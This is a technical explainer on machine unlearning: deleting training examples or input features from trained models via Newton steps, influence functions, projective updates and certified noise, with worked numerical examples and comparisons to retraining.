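# Deleting Data and Features from Trained Models: Approximate Unlearning and the Measurement of What Training Data Contributed

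## What deletion from a trained model is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning alters a trained machine-learning model so that it resembles one trained without certain data. This is needed because erasing a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, but *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2021) points out that information about a person can persist in a model's predictions after the erasure. Attackers have reconstructed training data from vision and language models. Developers may also want to remove records that are mislabelled, out of date or planted to corrupt the model. They could train a new model on the remaining data, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi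 and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern deep learning model.

Deletion can also be used to measure how data affected a model. If it takes little compute to produce the model that would have existed without the data, we can compare it with the actual model.

### Rows, columns and parts

Training data can be viewed as a table in which each row is one example (an email, a patient, a photograph) and each column is an input feature, such as how often the word "free" appears in the email, or the patient's age. Deleting a person's records removes rows, while deleting an input feature removes a column. For example, a lender that may no longer use age keeps all its customers' records but removes the age from each one. Deletion can also leave the table unchanged and remove part of the trained network, such as a weight, a module, or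 an internal feature (a pattern of activity that responds to some property of the input).

Separate research communities study how input features, training examples and model components affect a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three use the same few techniques under different names. The simplest is to change one of these elements and observe the effect on the output. Researchers cover a patch of an image with a grey square, drop a training example and retrain, or alter a neuron's activity while the network runs.

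Similar techniques can be used to delete training data, input features and neurons, but the three differ more in what counts as the right answer. A developer can retrain without a row or column of the data and use the resulting model for comparison. Covering part of an image with a grey square involves no retraining, so it shows how an existing model copes with a gap in its input. A model that had never had that input might have learned to rely on something else. For a neuron, it is hard to say what the comparison would be, because a network built without it would presumably learn to do the same job with other neurons.

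### The model that retraining would give

D is the training data and A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the trained model. The forget set S contains the examples to delete, and the rest of the data, D \ S, is the retain set. Running the same procedure on the retain set gives the retrained model, A(D \ S). An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model, the forget set and the training data, and returns an altered model that ought to resemble A(D \ S), using much less computation than retraining.

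Most training procedures adjust the numbers in a model, called parameters, to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, which is the curvature of the loss.

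A model with one parameter shows how the slope and curvature of the loss can be used to delete an example. Suppose the model predicts the same number for everybody and is trained on the values 2, 4 and 9. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, the best parameter is the mean, 5. Once the 9 is deleted, the loss on the two remaining values has a slope of (5 − 2) + (5 − 4) = 4 at 5, so 5 no longer minimizes it. The curvature is 2, one unit for each remaining example. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a downhill step of 2, from 5 to 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4 and the same parameter that retraining would give. A large network has many parameters, and the curvature of its loss changes from place to place, so the same step usually lands only near the retrained model.

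An even simpler way to delete a value from the toy model is to store the sum (15) and the count (3), subtract the value from the sum and one from the count, and divide again. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang built one of the first systematic unlearning methods on this idea in 2015. As the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes, they rewrote learning algorithms to depend on a small number of sums, so that deleting data meant subtracting its share and updating the model. SISA, a later method, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard held the example. These methods are exact, meaning that they give what retraining would have given, but the developer has to set them up before training begins. Approximate unlearning gains speed by allowing some gap between its result and the retrained model.

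Retraining on the same data with different random seeds gives slightly different weights, because the seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive. The target of unlearning is therefore a distribution of models. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines exact unlearning as equality between the distribution of models that U produces and the distribution that retraining on D \ S produces. U need not reproduce any particular retrained model, but it must be as likely to produce any given model as retraining is.

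Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax this equality into a guarantee with a dial on it. For every set T of possible models, they require

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the unlearned model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0, the two distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

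A model whose parameters are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a dataset in which each example has exactly one feature switched on and no two examples share a feature. If training starts from zero, the weight on a feature stays at exactly zero unless its example was in the data. A deletion that shrinks this weight to, say, 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight reveals that the example was there. Their method therefore adds enough random noise during training to hide any error the deletion leaves behind. Mercuri and colleagues restate the guarantee for a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is a weaker requirement because two networks with different weights can make the same predictions.

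### The difference between two models

Let f be any number that one can read off a model: its accuracy on a test, say, or the probability it gives to a particular sentence. The quantity behind the whole subject is

f(A(D)) − f(A(D \ S)),

averaged over random training runs where the randomness matters. If accuracy is 81% with S in the training data and 78% without it, S contributed three points. (When f is a loss, where lower is better, researchers often subtract the other way round.) Someone deleting data wants the second model. Someone valuing data wants the difference.

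*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) shows that deleting a training example can serve three purposes. Every example starts with a weight of 1, and setting one weight to 0 and refitting produces the unlearned model. Comparing its loss on a test question with the original model's loss measures the deleted example's effect on that question. The unlearned model's loss on the deleted example itself is used in leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data.

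Vitaly Feldman's 2020 measure of memorisation also compares training with and without an example. It is the probability that a model gives the example its training label when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model is unlikely to call it a chair unless it was trained on that photograph. A typical cat photograph with the right label scores low, because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs.

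Deleting data and measuring its contribution require different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80%, a model retrained without S would score 79%, and the unlearned model scores 78%. The unlearned model is one point off the retrained model, which its owner may accept, but using it to measure the contribution of S gives two points instead of one. An unlearned model could also score exactly 79% but keep a weight that reveals S was used in training, like the one in Guo and colleagues' example. The measurement would then be correct, but the person who asked for deletion would not have got it.

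Training a model "without S" requires choosing how long to train it. If S is large, a single pass over the remaining data takes fewer steps, so part of the damage comes from the shorter training. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) train the models with and without a dataset for the same number of steps because they want to know whether that type of data matters.

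### From measuring to deleting, and back

Deletion was used for measurement before it was used to honour requests to remove data. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each example in turn, retrains the model, and tests it on the held-out example, so a thousand examples require a thousand training runs. In 1996 Lars Kai Hansen and Jan Larsen proposed "linear unlearning", which estimates from the trained model what removing each example would do, without retraining. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) gave an exact method for support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on only some of their training examples. The method adds examples one at a time, keeping the solution exact throughout. Running it backwards removes an example, a step the paper also calls "unlearning". Two passes through the data then replace a separate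 training run for every example.

An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a model's trained parameters would change if a training example had less weight. Statisticians were using influence functions around 1980 to find data points that had an unusually large effect on a regression. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning to trace predictions back to training data. They removed influential training points one at a time, retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits after each removal, and found that the actual changes in test loss closely matched the estimates.

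By then privacy law had given deletion a purpose of its own, and Cao and Yang had named the field "machine unlearning". (Later papers sometimes credit them with the word "unlearning", but Hansen and Larsen, among others, had used it long before.) Earlier work had used the influence function's update to predict how a model would change, and Guo and colleagues then used it to change the model. Izzo and colleagues say explicitly that they adapted influence methods from interpretation and cross-validation to delete data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) says that most unlearning methods with proofs behind them first use a data attribution method to estimate the model without the deleted data, and then add noise. The noise has to cover the worst error the proof allows, so a tighter bound on the attribution method's error means less noise and less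 damage to the model.

More recent work uses unlearning to measure what training data contributed. Isonuma and Titov unlearn a dataset by gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the usual training update to raise the loss on that dataset, and then measure how the model's loss on a test set has changed. On eight datasets used to pretrain a small language model, their scores agreed with actual retraining much better than earlier influence measures did. They also showed that several of those earlier measures approximate a single step of unlearning, and that the choice of step determines which measure results. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) uses unlearning in calculating the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) applies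 the approach to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

The standard has not changed. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) still judges gradient-based unlearning by the gap between its outputs and those of "gold-standard retraining". The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the accuracy of most methods by that standard as poorly understood. It notes that most of the theory covers low-dimensional problems with convex losses (a single valley with one bottom), which are very different from those of a large neural network.

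### Untraining and unlearning

The word "unlearning" is now also used for a different task. Developers want to remove a language model's knowledge of how to build weapons, or an image generator's ability to copy an artist's style, and they start from a few examples of what they want removed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this is a separate problem and needs a separate name. In their terms, untraining removes the effect of having trained on the given examples, while unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept those examples illustrate, including whatever the model learned about it from other examples.

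The difference between untraining and unlearning can be illustrated with a model that has learned to recognise shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it misses the star because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

A model that still answers correctly on the forget set S may be a good result of untraining. If the model had memorised nothing in S, untraining should leave it unchanged, but the same result would be a complete failure of unlearning. The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, suits untraining. However, a model could pass this test for every example in S and still give instructions for building the weapon.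 Confusing the two goals causes problems in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods made for untraining failed catastrophically once the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

Retraining is the natural standard for untraining because the forget set S identifies the rows to remove, and the training procedure can run on the rest. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues offer a counterpart, which is to retrain without S_full, the set of all training examples that show the behaviour. But S does not determine S_full. Three recipes for explosives could be examples of explosives, chemistry or recipes. Someone working on a large pretrained language model also often has no access to its training data, and S may never have been part of that data. Some abilities do not come from any particular subset. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge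 detection, which a vision model may learn from all sorts of images, and they leave such general capabilities outside their definition.

Approximate unlearning, in the sense of imitating A(D \ S), is called untraining in this vocabulary, and measuring the contribution of S also requires it. If a language model trained on ten similar newspapers is retrained without one of them, it will probably still write competent news prose, so that newspaper's leave-one-out effect on news writing is close to zero. A procedure that removes the model's ability to write news altogether would wrongly attribute the combined effect of all ten newspapers to that one.

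## Deleting training examples from a linear model by formula

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. When a training example is deleted from such a model, a formula can compute new weights from the trained weights and the deleted example, without retraining. Researchers mostly use two formulas, the Newton step and the influence-function update. The two differ by only one symbol, but in some cases one is exact while the other barely changes the model.

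### Two formulas, two Hessians

Let θ̂ be the trained weights, which minimise the total loss over all n training examples. The retrained weights, θ_ret, minimise the loss over the retain set only. Newton's method approximates the retain-set loss by a bowl with the same slope and curvature at θ̂, then jumps to the bottom of the bowl:

θ_Newton = θ̂ − H_R⁻¹ g_R

Here g_R is the gradient of the retain-set loss at θ̂ and H_R is its Hessian. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian is the many-parameter version of dividing the slope by the curvature. Computing g_R does not require a pass over the retain set. The gradient of the full loss is zero at θ̂, so the retain set's gradient must be the exact negative of g_S, the sum of the forget set's gradients. The Newton step is therefore

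θ_Newton = θ̂ + H_R⁻¹ g_S.

The influence function comes from a different starting point. Give example i a weight w_i in the loss, and let θ(w) be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss. Whatever the weights are, the weighted gradients sum to zero at θ(w). Differentiating that condition with respect to w_i, at the point where every weight is 1, gives

g_i + H (∂θ/∂w_i) = 0, so ∂θ/∂w_i = −H⁻¹ g_i,

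where H is the Hessian of the loss on all the data. This is the rate at which the parameters move as example i gains weight. Deleting the example takes its weight from 1 down to 0. If the rate stayed constant all the way, the parameters would change by H⁻¹ g_i, and a whole forget set would give

θ_influence = θ̂ + H⁻¹ g_S.

The Newton step uses the curvature of the loss without the deleted examples, while the influence update uses the curvature over the full training set. The influence update is appealing in practice because a developer can invert H once and reuse the inverse for every deletion request, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set.

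The difference is easy to see in the model y = θx, which has a single weight. Fitting it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6) gives a weight equal to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 14/6 ≈ 2.33. Without the point (2, 6) it would be 2/2 = 1.00. At θ = 2.33 the model predicts 4.67 for the deleted point, which is 1.33 too low, so the point's gradient is −1.33 × 2 = −2.67. The curvature is the sum of x², which is 6 with the point and 2 without it.

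- Newton step: 2.33 − 2.67/2 = 1.00
- Influence update: 2.33 − 2.67/6 = 1.89

The Newton step is exact here because squared error has constant curvature, and the same holds for least squares with any number of features. In logistic regression, where the model outputs a probability, the curvature changes as the weights change, so one step only approximates the retrained model, though the approximation can be very close. The statistician Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 how accurate a single Newton step was for leaving one example out of a logistic regression.

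Leverage determines how far the influence update falls short. Deleting one example with features x from a least-squares fit subtracts the matrix xxᵀ from the Hessian, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

H_R⁻¹ g = H⁻¹ g / (1 − h), where h = xᵀH⁻¹x.

The number h is the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction at a training point rises when that point's own label rises by 1. In the example above, changing the label from 6 to 7 raises the prediction at x = 2 by 0.67, so the leverage is two thirds. The formula shows that the influence update has the right sign but is only 1 − h times the size of the exact change. Here 1 − h is one third, so the weight moves by 0.44 when it should move by 1.33.

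In a model without a penalty on its weights, the leverages of the training points add up to the number of parameters, d (in the example, 1/6 + 1/6 + 4/6 = 1), so the average leverage of n points is d/n. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001, and the influence update for a typical example is almost exact. With 500 features and 1,000 examples, it is 0.5, and the update makes about half the change that exact deletion would.

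### The projective residual update

Even when the inverse Hessian has already been computed, multiplying by it takes about d² operations, where d is the number of features. A spam filter with one feature per dictionary word can have thousands of features. Izzo and colleagues wanted an update whose computation time grows only in proportion to d. Their projective residual update first computes what the retrained model would predict for the deleted points, which is possible without retraining.

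In least squares, the predictions on the training data are a fixed matrix times the labels. Statisticians call it the hat matrix because it turns the labels y into the predictions ŷ ("y-hat"). If each row of a matrix X holds one example's features, and a ridge penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, the hat matrix is X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. Its entry h_ij is how much the prediction at point i rises when the label of point j rises by 1. The diagonal entries are called leverages.

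Now suppose someone keeps the deleted points in the data but replaces each of their labels with the retrained model's own prediction. The retrained model already has the lowest loss on the retain set, and it fits the relabelled points perfectly, so it is also the best fit to the altered data. The hat matrix applied to the altered labels must then return the retrained model's predictions. Write r_i for the trained model's error on deleted point i (label minus prediction) and e_i for the retrained model's error on it. The condition becomes

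e_i = r_i + Σ h_ij e_j, summed over the deleted points j.

With k deleted points this is k equations in k unknowns. For a single point it reduces to e = r/(1 − h). In the running example that is 1.33 divided by one third, or 4, so the retrained model must predict 6 − 4 = 2 at x = 2, which it does. Deleting (2, 6) together with one of the (1, 1) points gives errors of 4 and 0, also correct, because the retrained weight is still 1. (Anyone implementing the method should start from these equations. The paper's pseudocode divides h_ij by 1 − h_jj where the derivation calls for 1 − h_ii, and on this two-point deletion it returns 5.6 and 4.)

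The next step pairs each deleted input x_i with the retrained model's prediction for it, which makes a synthetic training point. The gradient of the squared loss on these synthetic points, taken at the trained weights, is

B(θ̂ − θ_ret), where B = Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

The developer can now compute the full correction, θ̂ − θ_ret, multiplied by a known matrix, B. B has no inverse when k is smaller than d, but its pseudoinverse undoes the multiplication in every direction that the deleted points cover. The main theorem follows: the update changes the weights by the projection of θ_ret − θ̂ onto the space spanned by the deleted points' features.

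For instance, suppose retraining would change two weights by 3 and 4, and the one deleted email contains only the word that the first weight applies to. The projective update changes the first weight by 3 and leaves the second alone. This reduces the model's distance from the retrained one from 5 to 4. No update built only from multiples of the deleted points' feature vectors can get closer.

The projective update takes about k²d operations, compared with d² for the influence method and kd² for an exact least-squares update. These counts exclude the roughly nd² operations needed to prepare the inverse Hessian and the hat matrix, which the developer can compute before any request arrives. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021) report speed-ups over exact retraining in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Algorithms*, the slides for their conference talk. For deleting one point with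 2,000 features, the projective update was 1,250 times faster and the influence method 244 times faster. With 3,000 features, they were 3,333 and 357 times faster. At that size, the projective update was also faster than the influence method for deleting 25 points, but not 50. The exact method took only about two seconds with 3,000 features, so the savings matter mainly to someone with much larger models or a constant stream of requests. A constant stream is also harder to handle, because the method is designed for one batch and the approximation gets worse as deletions accumulate.

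The projective update has its clearest advantage on outliers. If the features and label of the deleted point in the running example are multiplied by 10, to give (20, 60), the trained weight rises to 2.99 and the point's leverage to 400/402. Deleting the point should bring the weight back to 1.00. The projective update does this, but the influence update moves the weight only to 2.98. Izzo and colleagues prove that, in general, the influence update shrinks toward zero as the deleted point grows. This failure matters because corrupted records and extreme outliers are among the examples that developers most want to delete.

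Their simulations with 1,500 features measured how much of the original distance to the retrained weights was left after each update:

| Points deleted | Update | Ordinary points | Points scaled by 10 | Points scaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Influence | 38% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | Projective | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | Influence | 14% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | Projective | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Outliers do not hurt the projective update, but it never makes much of the needed change to the weights, because a hundred points span at most 100 of the 1,500 directions in which the weights might have to move. For ordinary points, the influence method is much better by this measure.

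### The feature injection test

A small distance can hide one revealing weight, as in Guo and colleagues' example. Izzo and colleagues had in mind a user who belongs to a small minority in the data and wants the model to forget whatever it learned about that group. Their feature injection test plants such a pattern and checks whether deletion removes it:

1. Choose examples to delete that all have the same label. Add a new input feature that is 1 for these examples and 0 for all others, so that it predicts their label perfectly.
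2. Train the model with a ridge penalty and record the weight it learns for the new feature.
3. Delete the chosen examples with the approximate method, read the weight again, and divide it by the recorded one. A score of 0 means the pattern has gone, and a score of 1 means that the deletion did nothing to it.

Exact retraining always scores 0. The new feature is zero throughout the retain set, so its weight affects the retain-set loss only through the penalty, which is smallest when the weight is zero. Without a penalty, any weight would fit equally well and the test would have no right answer. The Newton step also scores 0, even in logistic regression, because the penalty is quadratic and a single step reaches its minimum.

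The influence update does badly even in the simplest case. Let the forget set be one example with label 1 that is active only on the injected feature, and fit by least squares with a ridge penalty of 0.1. The trained weight is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. The example supplies 1 of the total curvature of 1.1 along this weight, so its leverage is also 0.909. The influence update therefore moves the weight only 9% of the way to zero. The projective update first computes the retrained model's prediction for the example. Dividing the trained model's error of 0.091 by 1 − 0.909 gives the retrained model's error, which is 1, and subtracting that from the label gives a prediction of 0. Fitting the synthetic point with label 0 then sets the weight to zero.

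This also happens in less artificial data. When few people share a feature, each person's data supplies much of the curvature along that feature's weight and so has high leverage there. The influence method is therefore least effective at deleting the features that distinguish a person from others.

In simulated logistic regressions with 1,000 features, the influence update left between 77% and 85% of the injected weight, whatever the size of the forget set. The projective update left anywhere from none to 86% of it. On accuracy alone, the Newton step was by far the best of the three. It left none of the injected weight and reduced the distance between the model's weights and the retrained ones to at most 10% of the original distance.

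That range arises because the projective update can erase the weight completely only if some combination of the deleted points isolates the injected feature. In these simulations, all the deleted points were active on the same randomly chosen features. When they shared about 50 of the 1,000 features (5%), the update left 44% of the weight after deleting 25 points, 2% after 50, and none after 100. When they shared about 100 features, it left 69%, 48% and none after the same numbers of deletions. One person's emails might well reuse a small vocabulary in this way, but the data in a batch of deletion requests from unrelated people probably would not.

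The experiment on real data used 2,100 Yelp reviews by 200 users. A linear model separated positive reviews from the rest, using counts of the 1,500 most common words as features. The data have no large outliers, and the influence update came closer to the retrained weights than the projective update did, so a developer who checked only parameter distance would have chosen it. But the influence update failed to remove the injected signal, which the projective update deleted much more effectively for the larger groups.

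### Hiding the remaining error with noise

Passing an injection test shows that one planted pattern is gone, but other traces may remain. Certified removal, the ε guarantee defined by Guo and colleagues, covers anything that could be learned from the final weights. The amount of noise it requires depends on the error of the deletion formula.

If the updated weights are known to lie within a distance r of the retrained weights, the guarantee can be met by adding a random vector b, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−(ε/r)‖b‖), where ‖b‖ is its length. Any final point is at most r further from one starting point (the updated or the retrained weights) than from the other, so its probabilities under the two differ by a factor of at most e^((ε/r) × r) = e^ε, as the guarantee requires. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, also prove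 the converse, that noise on this scale gives the guarantee only if the error is at most r. The guarantee compares the updated model with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise, so it does not promise the accuracy of an ordinary retrained model.

Guo and colleagues add noise during training by including a random linear term in the loss. An imperfect Newton step leaves a small gradient on the retain set, and the random term keeps an observer from telling whether that gradient came from a deleted example.

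The noise grows with the number of parameters. The random vector has an average length of d × r/ε, so with 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, it is on average a thousand times longer than the error it hides. This does not matter for least squares, because the Newton step leaves no error, but in logistic regression the noise can make the model useless.

Zou and colleagues study the case where the number of parameters, d, is comparable to the number of examples, n, and both are large. They find that a single Newton step is no longer enough, even to delete one example. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the noise has to be d times larger, and d grows too, so the disturbance to the model's predictions does not vanish as n grows. In their simulations, the noise required after one step damaged parts of the model unrelated to the deleted example. A second Newton step, with the gradient and Hessian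 recomputed at the new weights, reduces the error to the order of 1/n or less, and the disturbance from the noise then vanishes as n grows. Larger forget sets can need more steps. The proof covers forget sets that grow more slowly than the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million examples.

Zou and colleagues obtained this result by weakening the guarantee. The definition by Guo and colleagues must hold for every possible dataset, but when labels and features are unbounded, the worst-case error can be infinite, and no finite amount of noise would be enough. Zou and colleagues let the guarantee fail on a small fraction of datasets that tends to zero as n grows, so a regulator would have to accept that it might not hold for a particular database. They also assume normally distributed features and a penalty that keeps the loss curved everywhere.

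### Rescaled influence functions

Influence functions remain popular partly because they are additive, meaning that the estimated effect of deleting a set of examples is the sum of the estimated effects of deleting each one. A researcher can compute one vector per training example, then find the 50 examples that matter most to a prediction by sorting the examples by estimated effect. Newton steps are not additive, so finding the most influential set of 50 would mean trying an enormous number of sets.

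Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, keep the sum and correct each term in it. They take the Newton step for deleting each example by itself, and add those:

θ_rescaled = θ̂ + Σ H⁻¹ g_i / (1 − h_i), summed over the forget set.

In logistic regression, h_i is p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, where p_i is the predicted probability for example i. The correction therefore needs no further matrix inversion, and it added negligible running time in the experiments.

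In least squares, the rescaled estimate is exact when one point is deleted. Adding up the estimates for several deleted points is not exact, because each estimate is computed as if the other points were still in the data. If (2, 6) and one of the (1, 1) points are deleted from the running example, the correct weight is 1.00, but the rescaled sum gives 1.27 and the ordinary influence sum gives 2.11.

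Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with actual retraining on five image, email and sound classification tasks. Each task used logistic regression on word counts or on features from an existing neural network. They deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and recorded the change in test predictions, test loss and training loss. Influence typically underestimated the change. The rescaled estimates mostly fell on the line of perfect agreement, close to those of the Newton step, though they were visibly off on the sound recordings. Influence was about as accurate as the rescaled estimates when there were many more examples than features or when the ridge penalty was strong, both of which lower the leverage.

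The rescaling also explains why influence estimates often ranked forget sets in the right order even though they were too small on dataset after dataset, a puzzle that Koh and other colleagues raised in 2019. If most examples have similar leverage, their influence estimates are too small by roughly the same factor, so the order is preserved. When leverage varies, the order can be wrong too. On a task of classifying cats and dogs, the size of the underestimate varied so much with how the forget set was chosen that influence ranked the sets incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates ranked them correctly.

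High leverage also matters for spotting corrupted data. In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled picture to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck", and estimated how deleting it would change the model's output for that same picture. Influence tended to underestimate the change, so someone using it to find planted examples could overlook one with a large effect. The rescaled estimates were much closer. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not offer this as a general defence against poisoned data, and their method still needs the inverse Hessian, which is infeasible to compute for very large models.

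### How large the errors are

For a long time, the proofs lagged behind these experiments. Proofs about the Newton step assumed that the curvature of the loss stays above some positive minimum everywhere. Logistic regression breaks this assumption, because as the weights grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the curvature approaches zero. A ridge penalty of strength λ keeps the curvature above a positive minimum, but the proven error bound then grows with 1/λ³, and the λ that gives the best predictions is usually tiny. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, which Rubinstein and Hopkins released in December 2025, shows that with such a λ the older bounds scale roughly as k²n/d², so they get worse as the dataset grows, even though the actual error gets smaller.

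The new proof relies only on the neighbourhood of the point where the Newton step lands. If the Hessian stayed constant along the step, the retain-set gradient at that point would be zero, so the actual gradient is no larger than the change in the Hessian along the step multiplied by the step. If the loss is also curved enough around the landing point, a small gradient means that a minimum is nearby. A developer can check both conditions without knowing the retrained model's parameters.

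For logistic regression on normally distributed features, with k and d both much smaller than √n, the paper derives how the errors scale. Averaged over random forget sets, and ignoring constants and logarithms:

- distance from the Newton step to the retrained model: kd/n²
- distance from the influence update to the Newton step: √(kd) × (k + d)/n²

Ignoring constants, the older bound is around 1,000 for 100,000 examples, 100 features and 10 deletions, which is too large to be informative. The new bound is around 0.0000001, which implies that the Newton step is nearly perfect.

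The formula for influence's error is easier to interpret relative to the change in the weights. Deleting k random examples changes the weights by about √(kd)/n in this setting, and influence misses roughly d/n + k/n of that change. The term d/n is the average leverage, which the rescaled influence function corrects. The term k/n is the fraction of the data deleted. Removing a random 5% of the examples removes about 5% of the curvature in every direction, and no correction made one example at a time can account for that loss. The paper therefore proposes a second rescaling that multiplies the whole sum by n/(n − k). With both corrections, the additive estimate is about as accurate as the Newton step for random forget sets.

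By the same formulas, when the number of features d is much larger than the number of deletions k, the Newton step's error is smaller than the influence method's by a factor of about √(d/k), which is 10 for 400 features and 4 deletions. If someone chooses the forget set to make the error as large as possible, the Newton step is still more accurate when d is much larger than k, but it can lose this advantage when k is much larger than d.

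The ranking held on both simulated data and a set of film reviews. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the other two, especially for large deletions. The simulation used 65,536 examples and 512 features, which is outside the theorem's range because 512 is greater than √65,536 = 256. The pattern therefore seems to hold somewhat more widely than the theorem proves.

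Certified removal could use these tighter bounds to add less noise, but Rubinstein and Hopkins leave the design of such an algorithm to future work. Their general theorem also covers losses with several local minima, like those of neural networks. For these losses, it guarantees only that some local minimum of the loss on the remaining examples is near the parameters that the Newton step produces, and this may not be the minimum that retraining from scratch would reach.

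## Deleting an input feature

Removing an input feature from the training data changes every example that had a value for it. For a feature such as age, that is every row in the table, and *Benchmarking Federated Machine Unlearning methods for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that this leaves no difference between the forget set and the retain set. The standard of comparison is still a retrained model, here one trained without that column. But people also use "removing a feature" for operations on an already trained model that take less computation, and these can give very different results from retraining.

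### Masking, zeroing and retraining

Masking replaces the feature's value with zero, an average or a random value whenever the model makes a prediction, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Zeroing sets the feature's weight to zero and leaves the other weights as they were. Retraining fits all the remaining weights again without the feature.

In a linear model, masking a feature with 0 gives the same predictions as zeroing its weight, but masking it with its average does not. If a lender's model adds 0.02 to the score for each year of age, and the average age is 40, masking age with the average leaves the average score unchanged, while zeroing the weight lowers it by 0.8. Masking also leaves the age weight in the model, where anyone with access to the parameters can read it.

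Retraining differs from both because the other weights can adjust. Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, so that the features x₁ and x₂ are identical, and the target y equals that measurement, x. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. A light ridge penalty chooses one half for each, because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other such pair. (The penalty also shrinks both weights very slightly, which can be ignored here.) If x has mean 0 and variance 1, removing x₁ has these effects:

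| Operation | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0 |
| Mask x₁ with 0, or zero its weight | x/2 | 0.25 |
| Mask x₁ with a value from a random other example | x/2 plus unrelated noise | 0.5 |
| Retrain without x₁ | x | 0 |

Suppose a linear model with no intercept predicts from two identical features, x₁ and x₂, and gives them equal weight. Masking x₁ by setting it to zero halves every prediction. Retraining without x₁ moves all the weight to x₂ and leaves the predictions unchanged. Masking can therefore overstate what a feature contributed.

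*Unlearning to Protect* (2026), a paper on the security of internet-connected devices, presents adjusting a single weight as a practical way to make a model forget a feature without retraining. The adjustment stops the feature from affecting the output through that weight. In the example, however, it leaves a model whose predictions are off by half, and the weight of 0.5 on x₂ is still a result of training with x₁.

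### Tests of feature importance

Statisticians have long used the same operations to measure how much a feature matters. The test that corresponds to retraining is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input feature. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines LOCO as the average test loss of a model trained without the feature, minus that of the model trained with it. This is the difference f(A(D)) − f(A(D \ S)) again, with a column in place of S and the sign reversed because f is a loss.

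A test that requires less computation, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the trained model's predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this is misleading when features depend on each other, because shuffling creates combinations that are absent from the training data. For example, if the data include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one creates records of pregnant men. The result then depends on how the learning method extrapolates to such records.

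They tested this on simulated data with ten features whose true coefficients they knew. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order because they extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear.

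But even a linear model can give a masking score far above the LOCO score. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) works out the case of two normally distributed features with variance σ² and correlation ρ, where y is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise. The error that retraining without x₁ adds is

β₁²(1 − ρ²)σ².

The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of x₁'s variance that x₂ cannot predict. Masking x₁ with its average adds β₁²σ² regardless of the correlation. With β₁ = 1.5 and σ² = 1, masking adds 2.25, while retraining without x₁ adds 2.25 at ρ = 0, 0.43 at ρ = 0.9, and nothing when the features are identical.

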